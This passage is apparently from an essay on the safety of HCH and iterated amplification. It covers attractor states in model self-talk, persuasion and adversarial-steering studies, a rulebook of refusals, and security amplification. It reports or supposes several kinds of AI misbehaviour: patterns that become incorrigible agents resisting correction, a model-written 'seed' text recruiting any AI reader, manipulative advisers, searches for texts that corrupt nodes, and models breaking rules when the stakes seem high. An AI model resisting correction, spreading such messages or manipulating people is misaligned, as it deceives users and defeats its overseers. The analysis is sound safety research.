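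The answers matter more, because they determine the root's final answer. A node's answer depends on its question and on several replies at once, so there is very unlikely to be a small set of replies that forces the answer into the same set every time. Steiner therefore uses a looser idea, the probable attractor, a set that replies stay in with high probability from one level to the next. If that probability is 0.9 at every level, a pattern has a 53% chance of surviving six levels, the same figure as for deliberate conversion. A pattern could also become harder to escape with each level. If the chance of escape were one half at the first level, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third and so on, about 29% of such patterns would last forever in an infinitely tall tree.

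How much this matters depends on the depth of the tree and the size of the attractors. We can learn very little from attractors if there are countless tiny ones, or if patterns take a hundred levels to form and the tree has only six. Steiner calls his guesses speculation. He says probable attractors can seem either obviously common or obviously rare, depending on how one sets up the mathematics, and he isn't sure which view is right.

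If strong attractors exist, they would make answers worse without any malice, because they depend on human psychological weaknesses rather than on good reasoning. Steiner thinks this would be especially harmful in philosophy. A root that knows it may be stuck in an unproductive frame of mind could ask its copies to search widely for arguments that might change its view. It would then receive the arguments that had spread most easily through many copies of the same mind, which might not be the true ones. He concludes that this limits how deep and adventurous such searches can safely be.

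Another commenter on Steiner's post thought that ordinary incompetence was probably a bigger problem than harmful ideas, because HCH is a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running those. The two problems can look much the same from outside, since an attractor that makes every copy slightly overconfident is also a form of incompetence.

Christiano describes a more alarming version of this worry, in which a large group selects among patterns as well as repeating them. Nodes use some replies and ignore others, so patterns that are good at getting copied become more common. He suggests that such patterns might themselves become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", which would act like agents that pursue their own goals and resist correction. He thinks that making whole groups more reliable and harder to attack, in the same way as individuals, would probably solve this, but he finds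 the problem confusing and says the tools for analysing it are missing. A single tree leaves little room for this kind of selection, because each reply goes to one parent and the tree soon finishes. Repeated rounds of training would give it more time.

In the comments on Udell's post, Steiner called adversarial examples a somewhat misleading comparison. He said they are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't appear unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Unhelpful attractors need no adversary, because human nature already leads people to them, but a change to the system is more likely to remove them. Udell agreed on reflection. He had been thinking of texts that work like seizure-inducing lights, and he said Steiner's point about self-repair had changed his mind significantly. He added that adversarial examples would be less of an issue as long as HCH creates no adversaries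 inside itself. The objection about an outside attacker still stands, since an attacker can search for fragile texts that would never arise naturally.

A commenter on Steiner's post argued that attractors are no reason to prefer human research to HCH. If people could find a way to make AI safe, the commenter reasoned, a sufficiently reliable and extended imitation of those people would find it too, so human research must also be bound to end up in a bad attractor if the imitation is.

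Steiner agreed that ordinary human thought over time probably has attractors as well, but he saw three differences:

- HCH is a psychological monoculture. When everyone reacts in the same way, there is nobody to be bored by a fashionable idea or to find it ridiculous. Steiner expected this to make attractors longer-lived and stranger, and to let them draw in a wider range of starting points.
- Its messages are tiny compared with what people pass on to their future selves. Somebody who returns to a problem tomorrow remembers the doubts and dead ends that a written summary leaves out.
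- A node has to produce something that looks like an answer, whereas a person can simply go to bed undecided.

He thought that restricting messages might make the results less like what people normally produce. This is a problem for protecting nodes by letting them read less. A short message has less room for a harmful argument, but it also leaves out more of the original problem, which might have helped the next reader return to it.

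The commenter didn't accept the last difference. The people in the tree decide what counts as an answer, so one copy can hand the next an unfinished set of notes and ask it to continue. Learning the earlier results from text takes time, but longer sittings would allow for that. Developers could avoid the monoculture by imitating a community of researchers instead of one person, although including the entire world would probably let hostile AI in. Steiner conceded that accurate imitations of people could in theory do any research that people can do, and that these problems then have fairly obvious solutions. He thought the problems would be harder to solve in IDA, where a trained model only approximates the tree.

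He gave some reasons for this in the post. A model trained by IDA may both imitate how people reason and predict what they would write, and it could then learn to jump straight to the pattern that a long exchange would have ended in. Training may also reward it for steering people into states where they are easy to predict. Preventing this could require expensive training data in which real people wrote many of the answers. Inspection tools might catch a model that was deliberately writing contagious text, but they might miss a pattern that came from faithfully copying human reasoning.

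### Language models talking to themselves

Researchers can easily connect two copies of a language model and watch them exchange messages, which nobody can do with thousands of copies of a person. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a catalogue published in February 2026, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan let pairs of models talk for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss any topic.

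Many models ended up in a recognisable pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures and revise them in numbered versions. When the prompt told two copies to talk about climbing, they began with ordinary advice and ended by repeating that climbing grades are local. xAI's Grok drifted into mystical-sounding nonsense. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. In one conversation, two copies discussed self-awareness, agreed that they had finished, and exchanged empty messages until one remarked that the silence had also become a loop.

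In one mixed pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant about it, and then composed a "seed" text that told any AI reading it to take up the same vow. No experimenter had asked for a message that recruits its readers. Claude later pointed out that the two were stuck in a pattern and proposed stopping, but they went on to exchange symbols and farewells. This is a single conversation, and it doesn't show that the seed would have worked on another model. A later section covers experiments that tested messages written to spread in this way on networks of agents.

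Instructions helped only partly. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 rules against several habits, including designing frameworks and numbering versions. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the models had built a branching decision procedure. When the researchers added a specific topic, climbing, to the same rules, three runs stayed on it, though the models analysed falls from the wall much as they would normally analyse a faulty protocol.

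Anthropic has run similar tests on a larger scale. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models, describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 given minimal instructions. In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by turn 30 most had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average transcript. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

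Two other results in the same tests suggest how much the setting matters. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so before the spiritual stage, after about seven turns. Even when automated safety tests gave Opus 4 a specific job or role, it entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. One of these began with the model planning a criminal network and ended in Buddhist phrases. An attractor can evidently pull a model away from a good task or a bad one.

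Conversations between later models ended differently. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations ended with exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop.

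These changes fit Steiner's claim that altering a system can remove an attractor, though here another generally replaced it. The February catalogue found the same with OLMo, a model whose developers have released versions from many stages of training. At one early stage, every conversation became a perfect loop of two messages. Further training on people's preferences made conversations varied again, and late in the final stage four out of five turned into meditative fragments.

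Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in conversations with a set subject. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side for and the other against, and converted every response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, the responses started in a similar place for every model, then moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in comparable regions.

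Ko and Geiping's score for how far apart the regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own responses, and they treat values above one as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both models, so the score cannot fall below one, and two models with the same distribution of responses would score two. Several models scored below two or only slightly above it. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

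When different models debated, they drew each other away from their usual regions, and some had much more influence than others. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Conversations between copies of the same model stayed closer together than those between different models, as Steiner's point about monoculture would predict. However, a debate between two models is very different from a tree of people.

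These chats differ greatly from HCH. Both models in a chat can read the whole conversation, so every odd message stays in view and affects what follows, while a node starts fresh with one question and a few replies. Most of the chats had no purpose, whereas each node has a definite question to answer, and the questions get smaller until they run out. In a tree with six levels below the root, the longest path is six messages down and six back up, well short of 30 turns. These differences should weaken attractors. But a model in a chat can notice that it is going in circles, as Claude did with Grok, while a node can't see when thousands of other nodes are making the same odd move.

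The children's game of telephone is closer to a single branch of the tree. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of a model saw only its instructions and the previous copy's text. They started with 20 texts written by people and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

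To find attractors, the researchers compared each property of the text at the end of a chain with its value at the start. An attractor is strong if the starting value stops mattering, as when toxic and harmless texts all end up equally harmless, and weak if the initial differences remain. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger under open-ended instructions than under tight ones such as rephrasing. The texts at the end of a chain often differed from those after a single step, so testing one copy on one message would not have revealed how the chain would end.

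By this measure, a node that looks up the price of a tunnel should be fairly safe, and one that reflects on what the city ought to value should be less safe. But the chains lack an important check that HCH has, because nobody in them compares several replies and rejects the odd one out. They are also much longer than any path through a six-level tree. IDA could make up for some of that difference, since a bias too small to notice in one tree could grow over many rounds of training.

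## Whether people produce fewer harmful inputs than automated search

The estimates of how corruption spreads assumed that each node has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting something that corrupts it. If the real chance were a thousand times smaller, only about one question in 900 would have a corrupted node anywhere in its tree. Udell thinks developers can keep the chance small by having nodes think the way people do and keeping them away from open-ended computer searches. His argument goes roughly like this:

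1. People have been thinking and writing for thousands of years, and they have produced few texts that would overturn a careful reader's goals.
2. Human thinking must therefore be an inefficient way of turning time and effort into such texts.
3. Nobody can say the same about computer searches in general. Programs can run many computations that a brain can't, and there is no long record of what they find.
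4. An HCH whose nodes think like people, and avoid open-ended searches, will therefore miss most adversarial questions.

The argument fits Udell's belief that many harmful texts exist, because it is only about how often somebody finds one. It doesn't cover an outside attacker who has already searched for one.

### The historical record

Few known texts seem able, on their own, to turn a careful and forewarned reader against a job they had agreed to do. The obvious objection to this first step is that some religious and political texts have changed what millions of people live for. But most believers grew up with their religion, and adult converts have usually also been influenced by friends, meetings or a personal crisis. Most readers of even a very successful manifesto don't change their views.

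The historical record may leave out the texts that matter most for HCH, though. HCH consists of one person copied a million times, while texts become famous by influencing many different people. A text that would overturn only one person's goals leaves no trace in history, particularly if that person never came across it. Converts also seldom describe themselves as victims of a harmful text, since they usually think the author was right.

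The second step is about efficiency, so it depends on how much effort people put in as well as on what they produced. Most writers were keeping accounts, telling stories or arguing about grain prices, not trying to change anyone's goals. The small number of harmful texts therefore suggests that people rarely write one by accident, but it is weaker evidence about what they can do when they try. Missionaries and propagandists did try to change people's goals, with some success. The accidental rate applies to a tree whose nodes are all working in good faith, but a node that has already turned against the task will be trying to cause harm, and it may have thousands of helpers.

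HCH also does a great deal of thinking. Suppose that 100 billion people each thought for 30 years and together produced 3,000 texts that would corrupt the exemplar, or one text per billion years of thought. At that rate, a tree with six levels below the root, which does about 140 years of work on a question, would produce such a text for about one question in seven million. The ten-level tree that a commenter asked Christiano about does three million years of work, and would produce one for about one question in 330.

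The figure of 3,000 is invented, and the historical rate may not carry over to HCH. People have spent most of their time thinking about everyday matters that many others had already thought about, whereas a tree can spend all its time on one narrow subject and build on its own results. If 5,000 people had worked on decision theory for 80 years, that would total 400,000 person-years, and the ten-level tree would do more than seven times as much work on a single question. Udell's credible threats, if they exist, belong to this kind of subject. That nobody has found one yet is much weaker evidence when so few people have looked.

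### Whether a tree can stay human-like

The last step of the argument assumes that developers can restrict HCH to human-like thinking, but a model trained by IDA may reach the exemplar's answers by any method. The history of human thought is evidence only about models that reason much as the exemplar does. A model might instead search internally for text that its evaluators will accept, and still give the same answers on every question in the training data.

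This matters because a large tree contains many questions unlike those in the training data, and the two models could answer these very differently. If the imitation were perfect on every possible question, the nodes would receive the same texts either way. Developers would need a way to find out which kind of model they had before relying on Udell's argument.

Nodes may also need search programs to be useful. Engineers use such programs to find strong, cheap designs, and mathematicians use them to find proofs. Even the room in Udell's thought experiment has a powerful computer with research software. A tree that could never run a search would probably be safer, but people would have less reason to build it.

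Some searches are much riskier than others. The search for the most convincing transit proposal, described earlier, favours proposals that affect the reader's mind. If a node instead looks for the bus timetable with the shortest average wait, the program scores each timetable on waiting times, not on its effect on the reader, and returns a list of departures. A theorem prover falls somewhere in between. It looks for valid proofs, whatever anyone thinks of them, but in Udell's example the content of a valid proof frightens the researcher.

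A large tree could carry out a risky search without a computer. Suppose the root asks ten copies to write the most persuasive paragraph they can, and each copy asks ten more and passes on the best reply. With six levels, there are a million drafts at the bottom, and the root reads the winner. Each node has done something an ordinary editor might do, but together they have selected one text out of a million for its effect on a reader. The fact that humans do all the thinking is therefore only a rough guide to whether a process is safe. It may matter more whether any part of the process selects for an effect on whoever reads the result.

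### Why searching is more effective than writing

A search program repeatedly generates a text, scores it by estimating how the target would react, and keeps it if the score is high. This process doesn't require an explanation of why a text works.

Suppose one in ten million of the texts a competent writer might produce would corrupt the exemplar. A person drafts 20 texts a day, 250 working days a year, while a program generates and scores 1,000 every second, day and night.

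| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tried in a year | 5,000 | 31.5 billion |
| Harmful texts found in a year, on average | 0.0005 | 3,150 |
| Average time to find one | 2,000 years | 2 hours 47 minutes |

Over a 40-year career, the person has about a 2% chance of writing even one harmful text.

The program's speed helps only if its scores are accurate. It can't try ten million texts on the exemplar, so it has to use a model of how the exemplar would react, and the model will sometimes be wrong. If the model wrongly picks out one harmless text in 100,000, a search of ten million texts will produce about 100 false hits for each real one. Somebody would still have to test about a hundred texts on the exemplar, or on someone very similar, to find the one that works. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who gets only one attempt, but it doesn't protect a tree whose nodes read whatever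 their own searches return.

The example also assumes that the program can choose among sensible texts. Random strings would almost all be gibberish, so the success rate would be far lower. But a language model can now supply sensible candidates. Many search programs also make small changes to the best texts so far and score the results, so later candidates tend to be better.

People revise their drafts too, but they have to guess at the effect and will normally throw away a sentence that makes no sense. A program that selects only by score will keep such a sentence if it scores well. If the meaningless but harmful strings that Udell imagines exist, a program is much more likely to find them than a person is.

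### Programs that learn to steer people

Researchers have tested this method on people, using simple choices instead of persuasive texts. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) described a way to train an "adversary" that steers people towards a chosen behaviour. In the first experiment, a person chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and it was trained to make the person prefer one of them.

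Training an adversary on real people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict what a person would do next. They then trained the adversary against this network and tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary mainly did this by assigning the other square's rewards to moments when people were unlikely to choose that square, so they wouldn't see the rewards.

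Two further experiments used the same approach. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds, and it decided how much to pay back. It learned to repay generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. A second version, trained to make both sides earn the same, also produced more equal earnings than random repayments did.

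The adversary needed a good model of the people it was trying to influence. In the first experiment, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got simulated people to make the choice it was steering them towards 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the simulated people themselves. The rate fell from 76.4% to 70% with real people, which suggests that the simulation was imperfect, though Dezfouli and colleagues note that the two groups of people may have differed.

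This is awkward for IDA, which aims to train a model that responds to text as the exemplar would. Such a model is what an adversary needs to practise on, and it would be much more detailed than a network that predicts choices between two squares. Anyone with a copy could test texts on it as often as they liked, and so could a program that a node runs, if it had access to the model.

There is also evidence that clever people can do about as well as a trained adversary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced an international competition using the task with the two squares, to test whether models of choice are accurate enough to engineer behaviour. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the entry that produced the strongest preference, which was based on a hunch that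 people enjoy finding regular patterns. The program rewarded every second click on the target square, later every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern when the person switched. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same as with the trained adversary, and earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

The competition also had a track for reward schedules fixed in advance. *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers' accounts of the contest, reports that their best intuitive schedule scored about 64%, which was not significantly different from the score of that track's winner. But *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which reports on the competition as a whole, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape people's choices. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless that conclusion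 is mainly about the fixed schedules.

Either way, the machine had no large advantage in this task. But the human designers were trying to manipulate people, and they refined their program by testing it on colleagues. The competition therefore shows that people can manipulate others efficiently when they try to. That is a problem for Udell's second step if one takes it to cover deliberate attempts, but the result doesn't show how often people manipulate each other by accident.

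Search has a clearer advantage with images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers used neural networks to design small changes to pictures, then asked people what the pictures showed. Changes made using ordinary networks had very little effect on people's answers. But when the researchers used networks trained to withstand small changes, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category, with changes that the paper still counts as small. A person would probably not find these changes by hand, because each one is a pattern spread over many pixels.

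The difference between the two kinds of network again suggests that a search works on people only if its model resembles them closely enough. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that altered images affect people's judgments, but far less than they affect machines'. These results make it more plausible that people have hidden weaknesses. They don't show that any of these weaknesses affect a person's commitment to a task, because mistaking one object for another doesn't change someone's goals.

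### Persuasion by language models

Experiments on persuasion use text closer to what a node would read. The largest comparison between AI and skilled people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics.

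The researchers sought out good human persuaders. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best, and they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research on average, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

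| Persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they used more facts, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write like a debater, with about 50 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half, its lead disappeared.

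The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups, the average number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was saying something false.

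These results count against Udell's first impression that only strange, alien processes are more dangerous than people. An ordinary language model that writes ordinary arguments already persuades better than experts do. But the results are also somewhat reassuring, because there is no sign that the AI had found unusually powerful sentences. When it wrote at the same length and speed as a well-prepared person, it did no better. However, the models were following instructions to provide information and weren't searching through millions of texts for the most effective one, so the experiments can't show what such a search would find.

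A second study suggests that persuasion is much harder when the persuader can't choose the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their view.

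Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would have meant changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never heard its arguments, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among those who did hear them, so a passing remark evidently persuades less than a full argument. The hidden persuasion also made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

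A corrupted node is in a similar position when it has to hide an argument inside an answer about construction costs. The experiment suggests that such a brief argument would usually have very little effect. This is less reassuring in a branch of the tree that studies politics, where almost any answer has room for an argument and the parent may ask for the strongest arguments on each side.

Some AI advisers have had larger effects by giving bad advice on the subject the person asked about. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated several options in financial and emotional scenarios before and after talking with an AI agent. Some agents had a hidden reason to favour a harmful option. People with a manipulative agent rated the harmful option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower, than people with a neutral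 agent did. This resembles an HCH node that slants its answer about costs.

### From opinions to goals

None of these experiments produced anything like an adversarial question, which has to make a careful researcher deceive the people they work for. Someone whose support for a policy rises by 13 points still has the same job, friends and loyalties as before. Even the most dramatic result in Hackenburg and colleagues, that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, is about a single policy.

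The same paper also tested behaviour, which is more relevant here. People who had talked with an AI or a professional canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, and the canvassers by about 7. But giving pennies to a well-known charity costs almost nothing and fits what most people already value.

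The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. This hardly helps HCH, because a node works for only fifteen minutes or so before sending its reply. Even a change of mind that lasts an hour can do harm.

The averages are also a poor guide because experiments use the same method on hundreds of different people, and a text that shifts the average by a few points may leave most of them unmoved. An attacker who wants to corrupt HCH needs a text that works on one known person. But a well-chosen and forewarned exemplar may be much harder to persuade than the average participant, and nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

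Testing directly whether a search can turn people against their own goals would be unethical, so good evidence may never exist. Automated systems match or exceed skilled people at influencing opinions and simple choices. Udell's claim about goals rests on the historical record and the argument about search, and the experiments do little to confirm or refute it. Studies of AI agents can go further because researchers are free to corrupt the agents. A later section describes messages that evolved to spread among AI agents.

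### A rulebook for the exemplar

To put his argument into practice, Udell would have developers give the exemplar a rulebook before training starts, to follow in every answer. One rule is never to run an unconstrained search over computations. Another might be to answer political or decision-theoretic questions with "unable to safely answer this question". A model trained on the exemplar's answers should learn to follow the same rules.

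Formally, the model learns a new function in place of fₙ:

f′ₙ: Q → A*, where A* = A ∪ {refusal}.

f′ₙ returns a refusal for many questions that fₙ would have tried to answer. HCH with a rulebook, which is the limit of f′ₙ as n goes to infinity, can therefore do less than ordinary HCH. Udell accepts this limitation in exchange for safety.

Udell argues that developers can exclude most dangerous inputs, including ones they haven't foreseen, by ruling out whole areas of thought, though this also excludes a great deal that is harmless. The approach works best when dangerous inputs are concentrated in a few recognisable subjects, and does less to stop a harmful text that turns up in a question about an ordinary subject such as concrete.

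The rules would also be hard to apply to ordinary questions. Comparing the two transit designs involves deciding which neighbourhoods should benefit and how much the city should spend on people who don't own cars. A strict node would refuse these questions because they are political. If even one question in a thousand counts as political, a tree of 1,111,111 nodes will contain about 1,100 refusals, so a rule that made every parent refuse whenever a child did would block almost everything. Parents need to be able to answer without the refused parts, perhaps by giving the city the costs and journey times and leaving it to decide who should benefit. That would often be a good outcome, but the final answer would then depend on how well thousands of nodes handle missing answers.

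A node also has to read a question before it can refuse it. If Udell is right that ideological arguments need some length to work, a node can avoid them by stopping after the first few lines, but stopping early wouldn't help against a text that works at a glance. A node that has already turned against the task wouldn't feel bound by the rules, so a rulebook can reduce the number of nodes that become corrupt but can't stop corrupt nodes from corrupting others.

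The commenter who raised the problem of outside attackers thought Udell was overselling such measures. In one objection, the commenter quoted the writer Jason Crawford, who had asked how moral and social progress could keep up with science and technology. An HCH that avoids politics could make this imbalance worse, because it would speed up science and engineering but leave people to work out on their own what to do with the results.

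Udell agreed that people would have to give up this help for a while. He was sure they could reason better about politics than they do now, but only with enormous effort. He would leave politics to the more capable AI that HCH is supposed to help people build. This plan assumes that HCH doesn't create political problems too urgent to wait for its successor. For instance, someone would have to decide who controls the new systems.

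Decision theory is harder to postpone, since refusing to think about threats doesn't stop rivals from making them. Udell hoped nodes could study the useful parts safely, because some people had already made substantial progress in the field while thinking carefully about which ideas might be harmful to know. Their example is encouraging, but they were few, and a large tree could go much further into the subject. Nodes also couldn't do this work under a rule against answering any decision-theoretic questions. Developers would need a more precise rule, and might have to study the dangerous ideas themselves to write it.

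Another commenter doubted that a trained model would keep to the rules. Suppose the exemplar follows the rulebook in every training example, but none of these examples offers a very strong reason to break it. Later, a node finds that refusing a question would probably lead to many deaths. The training data fits a model that always obeys the rules as well as it fits one that obeys them unless the stakes are high enough. Developers who look only at the answers can't tell which one they have. The commenter added that a sensible person would break almost any fixed rule in some situation, so it isn't obvious which model the developers should want.

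Adversarial questions are likely to give a model strong reasons to break the rules, such as a credible threat of torture or a persuasive argument that the project will cause a disaster. A model that makes exceptions when the stakes seem high enough would therefore make them in the cases the rulebook was meant to cover.

Udell agreed that a model would have difficulty inferring the right behaviour in cases the training data leaves open. While working on the subject, he had come to think that IDA depends on developers already having a good way to ensure that a model has learned what they meant to teach it, such as very powerful tools for inspecting its internals. He said this premise worried him.

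## Breaking questions into safer pieces

A rulebook can't protect a node from a text that corrupts it at first glance. Christiano's proposal, security amplification, would organise the work so that no node ever reads anything complicated enough to corrupt it. If it worked, developers wouldn't need to know which subjects are dangerous or what an attack looks like.

### The basic hope

Suppose every question has some measurable complexity k, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person working alone. Every question simpler than kᴬ is safe for that person. If a group receives a more complex question and breaks it into pieces simpler than kᴬ, nobody in the group reads an attack. Corrupting the group therefore takes a more complex question than corrupting one member.

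The step can be repeated. The whole group can serve as a single agent with a higher threshold, and a group of such groups should have a higher threshold still. Christiano hopes that after enough rounds, the simplest remaining attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

Splitting has to stop at questions too simple to break down. Christiano calls these foundational and writes k⁰ for their complexity. The plan works only if kᴬ is greater than k⁰, because splitting can't protect a person who can be corrupted by a question as simple as "Which of these two numbers is larger?" So the exemplar has to be fairly secure to begin with. Christiano thinks people are, at least in the sense that other people can't reliably exploit them.

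He lists five things that somebody would have to provide or show:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down
2. a suitable definition of complexity
3. that every question above k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler pieces
4. that every question below k⁰ is safe
5. that the group behaves corrigibly as long as all its members do

### Complexity as the number of tries

Christiano's definition has little to do with length. He imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He would first pick a method at random, from all the methods he could think of that aren't actively evil. He might type random characters, ask about something from his own life, or sort all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose between them. µ(Q) is the probability that this process ends with question Q, and the complexity of Q is

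k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2. A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has 10 bits, and each extra bit makes it half as likely. Drawing a particular question of complexity k would take about 2ᵏ tries, which is about 134 million for 27 bits and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, so an exemplar's threshold probably lies between 27 and 100 bits.

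The picker has to be well-meaning because a malicious one would look for attacks. Attacks would then turn up often, and the definition would count them as simple.

An attacker may not care which of several questions works. Christiano therefore extends the definition to a probability distribution η over questions, whose complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any Q. For example, if an attacker chooses evenly among 1,024 questions of 40 bits each, the distribution has a complexity of 30 bits, because finding any one of them takes about a thousandth as many tries as finding a particular one.

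These figures assume that the attacker draws at random, without feedback. Suppose a lock has 100 switches, each either up or down. Trying whole combinations at random takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but if each switch clicks when it is in the right position, 100 flips are enough. A search program that scores its candidates against a model of the exemplar gets similar but weaker feedback, so k may greatly overstate the difficulty for such an attacker.

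### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Christiano gives the random picker one more method, which it uses half the time. It picks another question at random and returns one of the sub-questions that would come up in answering it. This makes sub-questions fairly likely by design.

Suppose each question leads to N sub-questions, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that could lead to a particular sub-question Q′. The picker uses this method with probability ½, starts from a given parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then returns Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up all the possible parents gives

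µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

µ(Q′) is greater than the sum, rather than equal to it, because the other methods could also produce Q′.

Now let Q be the actual parent. The sub-question is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), and the inequality guarantees this whenever

µ(Q) / Σ µ(Qᵢ) ≤ 1 / 2N.

The fraction on the left is the chance of guessing the parent correctly from the sub-question alone. So a sub-question is simpler than its parent if it could have come from so many questions that nobody can tell which one. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is an event. It might come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

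With 16 sub-questions per question, 1/(2N) is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each sub-question has to leave out more than about 5 bits of information about its parent before its complexity falls by a useful amount. The threshold is 3 bits with 4 sub-questions and 7 bits with 64, so splitting a question into more pieces helps only if each piece also reveals less about its parent.

Suppose that every sub-question discards 8 bits, which means that the parent accounts for only one 256th of the total probability of all the possible parents. The 5 bits count against this, leaving a net fall of at least 3 bits per level. A question of 100 bits would then shrink as follows:

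| Levels of splitting | Complexity, at most | Tries needed to draw such a question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 70 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 20 | 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 25 | 25 bits | 34 million |

Getting below 27 bits takes 25 levels. A full tree of that depth has 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰, nodes on its bottom level. A computer running a billion nodes every second would need about 40 trillion years to answer one question.

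Distillation makes the idea conceivable in practice. Developers would start with a person who is safe up to 27 bits and build a group that is safe up to 30. They would then train a model to imitate the group, use copies of that model as the members of the next group, and so on. After 25 rounds the threshold would be 102 bits, and answering a question would take one person and 16 calls to a model. Each round makes an attack eight times harder to find. Christiano wants the difficulty to multiply like this because adding a fixed amount per round would take far too long. But each round of training can also introduce new weaknesses, which splitting questions does not remove.

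The real fall could be larger than the formula suggests. People ask sub-questions such as "What is 12 times 15?" anyway, so the picker's other methods make them more likely. An attacker who chooses questions with some randomness also makes the parent harder to guess.

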